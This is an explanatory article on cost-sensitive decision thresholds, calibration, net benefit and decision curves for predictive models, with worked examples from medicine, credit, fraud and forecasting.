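# Interpretable and cost-sensitive models for decision support

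## What has to happen for a prediction to become a useful decision?

Decision support is the use of data or models to help a person or organisation choose an action. A hospital may use it to decide which patients need urgent attention, a bank to decide which payments to block, and a school to decide which pupils to offer extra help. Many of these tools contain a predictive model, which uses what the organisation knows about a case to estimate how likely some outcome, called the event, is. The event might be a disease, a default or a fraud. Acting on the model's output raises much the same difficulties whether the model is a simple regression on a handful of numbers or a large language model, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

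Business analysts divide this kind of work into three parts. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (Moesmann and Pedersen, 2024) traces the division to a 2010 paper from IBM. Descriptive analytics covers what has happened, such as how many patients developed sepsis, a life-threatening condition, last month. Predictive analytics covers what will happen, such as which of today's patients are likely to develop it. Prescriptive analytics recommends what to do, such as which patients to test first, given the staff on duty. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) treats the prescriptive task as the optimisation problem of finding the action with the lowest expected cost, given everything observed about the case. If a model only predicts, the action still has to be chosen some other way, often by a member of staff using a fixed cut-off.

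### From data to consequence

ADNEX is a model for women with an ovarian tumour who are about to have surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a worked example, which shows all the steps from prediction to decision.

1. The doctors have data about the patient before the operation.
2. From the data the model computes a predicted probability that the tumour is malignant.
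3. The hospital compares this number with a decision threshold, the predicted probability at or above which it takes the action. For ADNEX, experts often recommend 10%.
4. The surgeon acts: advanced surgery at or above the threshold, conservative surgery below it.
5. The action has an effect. Advanced surgery helps a woman whose tumour is malignant and does needless harm to one whose tumour is benign.
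6. The consequences follow: survival, complications, money, and operating time that another patient did not get.

Liu and colleagues write the same chain in symbols. *X* stands for the data, *Y* for the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not) and *D* for the decision. The model estimates the risk *R*(*X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), and the simplest decision rule is to act, *D* = 1, when the risk reaches a threshold *t*, that is, when *R*(*X*) ≥ *t*. They then add two quantities that a purely predictive model lacks: *Y*(1), the outcome if the organisation acts, and *Y*(0), the outcome if it does not. The treatment effect is the difference between them. Only one of the two outcomes occurs for any one person, so the effect cannot be calculated from a single record. A risk estimate does not include it either.

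Researchers in health informatics call a sequence like this an information value chain. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a systematic review, stresses that each stage depends on the one before and that completing one does not guarantee reaching the next. If each of the five steps between data and consequence worked in 80% of cases, independently of the others, only about a third of cases would complete all five.

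### Where the chain breaks

Problems can start with the choice of what to predict, before any model exists. What an organisation cares about is often missing from its records, so developers pick a stand-in. ImpactPro, a tool that helps to decide which patients enter a programme for people at high medical risk, predicts health-care costs. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example of a mismatch, because some people have poor access to care and their costs are therefore a bad guide to their needs. Liu and colleagues are reluctant to attribute such a choice to naivety, since health-care providers collect much of their data to bill insurers, and costs are what they have. The mismatch can also be between the tool and its user. In child welfare, according to *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026),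 caseworkers may be looking for immediate danger to a child while the tool predicts the long-term risk of another referral.

Predicted probabilities can also be poor in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases with the event above cases without it. It is usually measured by the AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a random case with the event gets a higher predicted probability than a random case without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the event. A model can be good at either without being good at the other. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the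 ranking or the AUC, but every woman would fall below the threshold and the model would never recommend advanced surgery.

The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of health-care software, is the best-known failure of discrimination. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recounts that Wong and colleagues checked the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and Liu and colleagues add that it still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Changing the threshold would have reduced one of these faults but worsened the other, because the model ranked patients too poorly for any threshold to keep both low.

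Calibration tends to fail when a model is used in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, was built from 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the original data. The same score therefore corresponds to a much lower risk in those places, and courts detain too many people.

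Even a good probability needs a sensible threshold. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%, so a woman with a predicted risk of 20% would get advanced surgery under some of them and conservative surgery under others. These differences may be reasonable, because the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and people can disagree about that. It is more worrying when nobody can say where a threshold came from, which is Liu and colleagues' complaint about a widely circulated chart that turns Public Safety Assessment scores into recommendations.

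Someone then has to act on the model's output, and often this doesn't happen. At one site in the *Sociotechnical Challenges* review, software produced medical histories that doctors rarely saw, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

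Sometimes a prediction gives staff nothing to do. Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann (2026), in *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support*, imagine an intensive care unit with an alert that goes off when a patient's predicted probability of needing intubation within 48 hours passes 50%. A doctor responds and finds that the patient looks well. Staff already record vital signs every hour, more breathing support is not yet justified, and further tests would be unlikely to change anyone's mind. Even if the prediction were close to perfect, the team would carry on as before. Vinnakota and colleagues cite research on alert fatigue in which staff often override or ignore 70–80% of alerts, and they take rates like that as a sign that the alerts leave little to act on (though staff also override alerts that are wrong). *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians,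 accordingly puts the question of what decision a new tool changes ahead of all others.

People also rely less on a tool when they realise that it leaves out something they can see for themselves, such as how a patient looks. A user who can see what the model already includes can better judge what to add. An interpretable model has rules or terms that a person can read and follow, such as three if-then rules about age and past crimes. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account, produced after the prediction, of why a model gave its output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, emphasises that such an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first and can therefore misrepresent it.

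Even when people act on a prediction, the action may have little effect. Since 2012 Wisconsin has given its public schools a yearly estimate of each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the estimates sorted pupils well. Nearly 97% of those in the low-risk group graduated on time, against 70% of those in the high-risk group. To find out whether the warnings helped, they compared pupils just on either side of the line between risk categories, who should be nearly alike except for the label. The higher-risk label may have raised the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so it may have had no effect. One possible reason, they suggest, is that schools lack the guidance and resources to turn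 a warning into effective help. Results can be better when help is provided along with the prediction. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

An accurate model can make people worse off and still look accurate afterwards. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on realistic medical assumptions. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer end-stage cancer patients because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing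 tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit and continues it for those who would not. The untreated patients die even sooner than they would have with radiotherapy, which matches the model's predictions, so its AUC still looks good.

The proofs in that paper cover a simplified setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. There, van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model which is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has been useless for their decisions. This is because if doctors act on, say, a predicted 30% risk of death and the action works, fewer than 30% of those patients die, and the prediction turns out too high.

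### Two models, 1,000 cases

Most evaluations count how often the model was right and don't measure the consequences. Once a threshold determines which cases the model flags, each case falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a flagged case in which the event occurs, and a false positive is a flagged case in which it does not. A false negative is an unflagged case in which the event occurs, and a true negative is an unflagged case in which it does not. Accuracy is the share of all cases that are true positives or true negatives.

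Imagine 1,000 cases, of which 100 have the event, so that the base rate is 10%. Two models examine the same cases.

| Model A | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

| Model B | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 160 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 740 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

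Model A is right in 40 + 890 = 930 cases, an accuracy of 93%. Model B is right in 90 + 740 = 830, or 83%. An organisation that used no model and flagged nobody would be right in the 900 cases without the event, or 90%. By accuracy, Model B is worse than doing nothing, even though it finds 90 of the 100 events and doing nothing finds none. Accuracy counts a false positive and a false negative as equally bad, yet Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, found that it was the most common measure at two of the three 2024 research conferences they surveyed.

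In the spring of 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given district, and 96.6% of them were correct. Two months after Finley published the results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), which recounts the episode, reports that Finley correctly predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms. That November, the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analysis of a weather forecast's monetary value.

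The tables don't give the AUC or calibration of either model, and A and B could even be one model with two different thresholds. They also don't show which is better to use. A perfect prediction would rank first for every purpose, but the ranking of two imperfect ones can change with the purpose, as *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) illustrates. Model B finds 50 events that Model A misses, but it raises 150 more false alarms. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error and on whether anyone has time to deal with 250 flagged cases.

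## How do the costs of errors determine when to act?

Analysts weigh missed events against false alarms using a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each action under each true outcome. With two actions and two outcomes, the table has four entries, named here after the four groups of cases.

| | Event occurs | Event does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C(TP) | C(FP) |
| Do not act | C(FN) | C(TN) |

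The entries can measure money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, as Elkan notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Machine learning researchers usually cite this short paper for how to turn such a table into a rule for acting. Doctors had the idea earlier. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Pauker and Kassirer, who published "The threshold approach to clinical decision making" in 1980, with introducing it in medicine.

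### From four costs to one threshold

Suppose that a model gives a case the probability *p* of having the event, and that this probability is correct.

1. Acting costs C(TP) if the event occurs and C(FP) if it doesn't. Its expected cost, meaning the average over many cases like this one, is *p* × C(TP) + (1 − *p*) × C(FP).
2. Not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C(FN) + (1 − *p*) × C(TN).
3. Acting is at least as good as not acting when the first amount is no larger than the second. Collecting the terms gives (1 − *p*) × [C(FP) − C(TN)] ≤ *p* × [C(FN) − C(TP)]. The left side is the harm of acting needlessly and the right side is the benefit of acting when it is needed, each multiplied by its probability.
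4. The two sides are equal at the decision threshold, *t* = [C(FP) − C(TN)] / [C(FP) − C(TN) + C(FN) − C(TP)].

If correct decisions have no cost, C(TP) and C(TN) are zero and the formula simplifies to *t* = C(FP) / [C(FP) + C(FN)]. When both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is also the default in much software. When a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1/10. The threshold exceeds 0.5 when a false positive is worse than a false negative. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a proposal for allocating donor kidneys, sets the cost of a false negative at half that of a false positive, which gives a threshold of 2/3.

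Elkan calls a cost matrix reasonable if C(FP) is greater than C(TN) and C(FN) is greater than C(TP), meaning that the wrong decision costs more than the right one. If only the first condition fails, acting is never the worse choice, so the organisation should act on every case and doesn't need a model. If only the second fails, it should never act. The intubation alert described earlier is close to this second case, because responding to it takes up a doctor's time without helping the patient, even when the patient will need intubation.

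Elkan does not spell out what happens when both conditions fail. The inequality reverses, and the organisation should act on the cases *below* the threshold. This happens, for example, when a bank predicts default and treats "approve the loan" as the action. Nothing is wrong with the bank's costs, and it only has to treat "refuse the loan" as the action to restore the original inequality.

The formula includes four costs, but the decision depends on only one ratio. Multiplying all the costs by the same number, as when converting pounds to pence, does not change the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) shows that adding the same amount to both entries in a column doesn't change it either, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

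The derivation assumes a calibrated model. If the probabilities are wrong but the ranking is good, Elkan recommends trying different thresholds on past cases and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. He has in mind naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases correctly.

### What Models A and B cost

Suppose that a false positive costs 1, a false negative costs 9 and correct decisions cost nothing, so that the threshold is 0.1. The two models from the previous section, along with the two policies that need no model, then have these costs over the 1,000 cases:

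| | False positives | False negatives | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Model A | 10 | 60 | 10 + 540 = 550 |
| Model B | 160 | 10 | 160 + 90 = 250 |
| Flag everybody | 900 | 0 | 900 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A, but its errors cost less than half as much in total. If all errors were weighted equally, as they are when measuring accuracy, and each cost 1, Model A would have the lower total, at 70 compared with 170 for Model B.

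Switching from A to B avoids 50 false negatives but adds 150 false positives, so it lowers the total cost only if a false negative costs more than three times as much as a false positive. The threshold formula gives the same result. If A and B are one model with two thresholds, the 200 cases that only B flags contain 50 events, a rate of 25%. Acting on these cases is worthwhile when the right threshold is below 25%, which is true when the cost ratio is above 3 to 1.

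### Counting from one baseline

A cost matrix can look sensible and still be inconsistent. Elkan's example comes from the German credit data, a set of records on loan applicants that researchers have long used to test classifiers. The data came with this matrix:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

The informal reasoning behind the cost matrix is that correct decisions cost nothing, turning away a good customer forgoes a profit of 1, and lending to a defaulter loses the principal of 5. Elkan objects that a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash position whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries in the top row should be equal.

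To prove that the matrix is incoherent, he compares two scenarios. In the first, the bank has one customer of each of the four types. It gains nothing from the two it refuses, loses 5 on the defaulter and earns 1 from the customer who repays, so its assets change by −4. In the second, it lends to four customers who all repay, and its assets change by +4. Any sound accounting method must reproduce this difference of 8, but under the matrix the first scenario costs 0 + 1 + 5 + 0 = 6 and the second costs 0, a difference of only 6.

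The mistake is that the entries in the matrix have different baselines. The 5 is a loss compared with the bank's position before the decision, while the 1 is a loss compared with what the bank could have earned. Elkan advises counting benefits instead of costs and measuring them all from the situation before the decision. The benefit is then 0 for refusing either kind of customer, −5 for approving a defaulter and +1 for approving a good customer.

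By Ling and Sheng's rule, the error can't affect any decision, because the faulty matrix differs from the correct one only by an extra cost of 1 in both entries of the "would repay" column. Under both matrices, the bank should refuse applicants whose probability of default is 1/6 or more. The difference in cost between two policies for the same applicants is also the same under both. But the faulty matrix distorts comparisons between groups with different numbers of good customers, such as the applicants at two branches. Elkan's second scenario has two more good customers than the first, which accounts for the missing 2.

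An analyst might instead enter the profit of 1 twice, as a cost of refusing a good customer and as a benefit of approving one. The threshold would then be 2/7, or about 29%, and the bank would approve many loans that lose money on average.

The popular open-source machine learning library scikit-learn still uses the German credit matrix as a teaching example, in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. There, replacing the default threshold of 0.5 with one tuned to the costs improves the result by a factor of almost two. But the example gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, while Elkan's formula, which it cites, gives 1/(1 + 5) = 1/6 because the costs are in a ratio of 1 to 5. The difference matters for an applicant with an 18% probability of default. Approving the loan loses the bank 0.18 × 5 − 0.82 × 1 = 0.08 on average, but the bank would approve it under a threshold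 of 1/5.

### When the cost depends on the case

A single threshold is enough only if every false positive costs the same and every false negative costs the same. With card payments this is plainly untrue, because a missed fraud of $1,000 costs the bank far more than a missed fraud of $10. Statisticians call this an instance-dependent cost, an error cost that differs from case to case. Elkan gives the following benefits for a payment of *x* dollars, measured from the bank's position before it decides:

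| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +$20 | −$20 |
| Approve | −*x* | +0.02*x* |

The bank is liable for fraud, so it loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment. It earns 2% of the amount when it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one has some value because it may prevent further fraud or help the police make an arrest.

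If the probability of fraud is *p*, refusing brings 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 20 on average. Approving brings −*xp* + 0.02*x*(1 − *p*) = 0.02*x* − 1.02*xp*. Refusing is therefore better when *p* exceeds (20 + 0.02*x*) / (40 + 1.02*x*).

This threshold is about 40% for a $10 payment, 15.5% for a $100 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 payment. So the bank should approve a $10 payment with a 30% probability of fraud but refuse a $1,000 payment with a 5% probability. Refusing the $1,000 payment loses $18 on average, mostly from annoying legitimate customers, but approving it would lose $31. The threshold keeps falling as payments get larger, but never below about 2%, because the commission on a legitimate payment grows along with the possible loss.

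In medicine, the right threshold for acting can differ between patients with the same disease. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that helps decide which men should have a prostate biopsy. Younger men have more years of life to gain from finding a cancer early, and older men have a higher risk of complications, so the threshold should probably rise with age. The threshold can also depend on what the doctor offers. For someone at risk of heart disease, Millard and colleagues would set a lower threshold for lifestyle advice alone than for the same advice combined with statins, which cost more and have side effects.

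### Where the costs come from

In the payment example the bank knows the amount and its commission, but the two $20 figures are rough guesses, and the threshold depends on them. In scikit-learn's version of the example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains €50 and refusing a legitimate one loses €5, so the threshold for a payment of 100 is 4.5% instead of 15.5%. *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics*, a tutorial from the software company Probabl, suggests estimating the cost of refusing a legitimate payment from its parts: the cost of customer support, plus the cost of losing a customer multiplied by how much a refusal adds to the chance that the customer leaves. If support costs $4 and a refusal adds a 2% chance of losing a customer worth $300, the total is $10. This is still an estimate, but staff in different departments can check the parts.

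Doctors can set a similar threshold using harm to patients instead of money. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) calculate a threshold for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, from the percentage of women who die or become severely ill after each kind of decision. They estimate 95% for women with an undetected cancer, 15% for women with a detected and treated cancer, and 5% for women who have unnecessary surgery on a benign tumour. They assign 0% to true negatives because the ultrasound examination behind the prediction is very safe. The threshold is therefore 5 / (5 + 95 − 15), or about 6%.

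In these data, a threshold of 6% catches 98% of the cancers, and 61% of the women with benign tumours correctly fall below it. A threshold of 31% makes the fewest errors. With it, 85% of the women with benign tumours fall below the threshold, but it catches only 88% of the cancers, missing about six times as many as the 6% threshold.

These inputs are debatable. The calculation treats a death and a severe complication as equally bad. If unnecessary surgery were twice as harmful as Wynants and colleagues assume, the threshold would be 11%. They add that a false positive should count for more where waiting lists are long, because it delays treatment for someone who needs it.

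The other approach is to ask people for a threshold directly. Clinicians gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX, which Van Calster and colleagues translate into trade-offs. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with a malignant tumour. The commonly recommended 10% means accepting up to 9, and 40% means accepting up to 3 for every 2. The clinicians at the two ends of the range therefore differ by a factor of almost 13 in how they weigh the harm of unnecessary surgery against the benefit of necessary surgery.

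Patients and professionals can also weigh errors differently. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 professionals to choose between two versions of a CT scan that screens for bowel cancer. The enhanced version found one more cancer per 5,000 people but produced more false positives, each of which meant an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median patient would accept 4,250 extra false positives to find one more cancer, while the median professional would accept 1,250.

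It is unclear how literally to take these numbers. The experiment offered no more than 4,250 false positives per extra cancer found, and a quarter of the participants preferred the enhanced scan however many it produced, so the real figure for patients may be even higher. But Boone and colleagues told participants that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 1 person in 500. At that rate, 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations for each extra cancer found. A third of the people who at first accepted any number of false positives changed their minds after seeing slides that stressed the harms.

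*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* reports that some participants argued strongly for avoiding death even when it was very unlikely, although the harm to be weighed is severity multiplied by probability. Two ways of asking for action thresholds also gave systematically different answers.

Even within one group of hospitals, the threshold for treatment can depend heavily on the method used to derive it. Heparin prevents blood clots in hospital patients but can cause bleeding. Guidelines recommend it only for patients at high risk of a clot, but don't specify what probability counts as high. Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, derived this threshold in several ways, using a survey of 214 doctors and the records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals. Their cost-effectiveness calculation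 measures health in quality-adjusted life-years, which combine length and quality of life, and values each one at $100,000.

| Basis for the threshold | Probability of a clot | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any expected gain in health, ignoring money | 0.3% | 100% |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1.0% | 30% |
| Point at which doctors treated half of patients | 1.25% | 26% |
| Doctors' answers to the survey | 5.4% | Under 4% |

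Putting a price on health accounts for the entire gap between the first two rows. Treating everyone would prevent the most harm, but it would mean giving heparin to 1,035 more patients for each clot or major bleed avoided, compared with a threshold of 0.9%. The gap between the last two rows is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to learn the costs by asking doctors. The doctors said they would call a patient high-risk only at about 5%, but doctors at the same hospitals had been treating patients at a quarter of that risk.

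The two kinds of error often harm different people. If a court detains a defendant who would not have committed a crime, the false positive harms the defendant, and if it releases one who does, the false negative harms the victim. Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to compare these harms by asking people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. The answers suggest that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. They conclude that no existing risk tool can identify people whose risk is that high.

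### If nobody knows the costs

Every threshold implies a cost ratio, even if an organisation chooses it on statistical grounds to avoid the disagreement over costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, a threshold of *t* is right only when a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

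Statistical rules for choosing a threshold also imply a cost ratio. Picking the threshold with the fewest errors assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Another popular rule maximises the Youden index, which is the share of events that the model flags plus the share of non-events that it doesn't flag, minus 1. According to Van Calster and colleagues, this implicitly makes the base rate the best threshold. Under this rule, a missed case counts as about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm for a disease that affects 41% of patients, and 99 times as bad for one that affects 1%. You can't infer how much harm a disease does from how common it is, so this is a strange way to arrive at a cost ratio.

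Large language models also have cost ratios of this kind, which users can't see. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave several models written descriptions of patients. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. They used both sets of answers to calculate the cost ratio that best explained each model's recommendations. The ratios varied widely between models, and even between settings of the same model, although all the models ranked the patients well.

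Yamin and colleagues began with ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that in an earlier test caught only 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other patients. They could no longer query the service, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind it. When they told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. A lower threshold for referral can't fully explain this, because it would normally add some unnecessary referrals too. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities should have allowed, and suggest that it may not have weighted the two errors consistently.

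The reply to the objection is partly right. Anyone who uses a threshold acts as if the costs stood in some ratio, but that ratio may not reflect what anyone actually values. Most of the language models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, which distorts any ratio calculated from them, and a doctor may use a threshold simply because it is in a guideline. The implied ratio is more useful as a check on the threshold. If a hospital's threshold is 40%, its doctors can ask whether they think missing a cancer is only one and a half times as bad as operating needlessly, and change the threshold if they don't.

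Choosing a model often requires only a rough range for how much worse a false negative is than a false positive. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking people for the largest and smallest number of false positives they would accept for one true positive. Model B is a better choice than Model A, flagging nobody, or flagging everybody whenever a false negative is between 3 and 74 times as bad as a false positive. People who put the ratio at 5 or at 50 can therefore agree to use Model B. Anyone who put it at 2 would prefer Model A, and the group would have to settle the disagreement or score both models over the whole range of ratios.

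## Which measures show whether a model will lead to good decisions?

Flores and colleagues choose a measure based on two features of the decision. The first is whether the organisation can decide each case separately or has a quota, such as ten intensive care beds. The second is whether it knows the decision threshold, or the size of the quota, when it chooses the model.

| | Separate decisions | Quota |
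|---|---|---|
| Threshold or quota known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among the flagged cases |
| Threshold or quota uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision–recall curve |

Precision is the share of flagged cases in which the event occurs. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of events that the model flags. Model B from the earlier example flags 250 cases, and 90 of them have the event, so its precision is 36%. Its recall is 90%. The Brier score and log loss measure how far the predicted probabilities are from what happened.

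Flores and colleagues think separate decisions with an uncertain threshold are the most common situation in practice. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check which measures were reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and the AUC was the most common at the third, a health-care conference. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score, log loss or a similar measure.

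They relate the measures in the table to a single quantity, regret. Regret is the extra cost of the decisions taken compared with the best possible decisions, which would be to act on every case with the event and on no others. Suppose that the costs of the two errors are scaled to add up to 1, so that a false positive costs *c* and a false negative costs 1 − *c*. The right threshold is then simply *c*, and the average regret over *n* cases is

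*R*(*c*) = *c* × FP/*n* + (1 − *c*) × FN/*n*

Here FP counts the false positives and FN the false negatives. If a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive, *c* is 0.1. Model A, with 10 false positives and 60 false negatives in 1,000 cases, has a regret of 0.001 + 0.054 = 0.055. Model B, with 160 and 10, has 0.016 + 0.009 = 0.025. Measures differ in which values of *c* they include and how much weight each value gets.

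### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually express the same comparison as net benefit, which is true positives (TP) minus false positives weighted by their relative harm, per case examined:

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a threshold *t* of 0.1, the weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Model A has a net benefit of 0.040 − 0.010/9 = 0.039, and Model B has 0.090 − 0.160/9 = 0.072. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0 at every threshold. Flagging everybody also has a net benefit of 0 here (0.100 − 0.900/9), but only because the threshold equals the base rate.

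Net benefit can be expressed as an equivalent number of events found with no false alarms. For Model B, it is 72 per 1,000 cases, 33 more than for Model A. At any one threshold, net benefit and regret rank models in the same order, because net benefit equals the base rate minus *R*/(1 − *t*).

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 for people who can't agree on one threshold, or whose patients have different ones. These are some points on the curves for the two models, assuming that each flags the same cases throughout. (A model that outputs probabilities would flag fewer cases as the threshold rose.)

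| Threshold | Flag nobody | Flag everybody | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.088 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.072 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.125 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| 30% | 0 | −0.286 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.800 | 0.030 | −0.070 |

Reading a decision curve starts with deciding which thresholds are plausible and ignoring the rest of the plot. The best option at each remaining threshold is the one with the highest net benefit. Here Model B is best between about 1.3% and 25%, and Model A is best from there up to 80%. An organisation with a threshold of 1% would do better to flag everybody than to use either model.

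*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) gives two checks that explain where a curve lies. A model is better than flagging nobody if the event rate among the cases it flags is above the threshold, and better than flagging everybody if the rate among the cases it doesn't flag is below the threshold. For Model B these rates are 36% and 1.3%, so it is better than both at any threshold in between.

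The same checks can settle the argument about Finley's tornado forecasts. Finley predicted a tornado in 100 districts, and one struck in 28 of them. One also struck in 23 of the other 2,703, or 0.9%. His forecasts were therefore better than always saying "no tornado" for anyone with a threshold below 28%, which means anyone who thought a missed tornado was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people in the path of a tornado would have been better off using Finley's forecasts, even though Gilbert was right about their accuracy.

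Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, had a higher net benefit than either default at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range clinicians had proposed. The clinicians could therefore disagree about the threshold and still agree to use the model.

Decision curves are estimated from a sample of cases, so small gaps between them may be due to chance. Hoessly recommends showing this uncertainty, for example with confidence bands. Van Calster and colleagues usually advise reporting confidence intervals but make an exception for decision curves, because some decision analysts argue that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the best expected result, even if its lead is uncertain. That makes sense for choosing between two models that are ready to use, but the uncertainty still matters to anyone deciding whether to collect more data first.

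### Accuracy, F1 and the Youden index

Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it corresponds to regret with *c* set to 1/2: accuracy = 1 − 2*R*(1/2). For Model A this is 1 − 2 × 0.035, or 93%. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) proposes a weighted version of accuracy that still runs from 0 to 1 but ranks models by their total error cost, as long as the costs don't vary from case to case.

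*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) assesses 32 measures, including accuracy, against two criteria. A measure should be proper, meaning that incorrect probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. It should also describe either statistical performance alone or the value of decisions with the costs of errors properly included, without mixing the two. Of the 32 measures, 17 meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

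Accuracy fails the first criterion for most thresholds. Suppose the threshold is 10% and every patient in a group has a true risk of 20%. A model that correctly predicts 20% flags them all and has an expected accuracy of 20%, while a model that wrongly predicts 5% flags none of them and has an expected accuracy of 80%.

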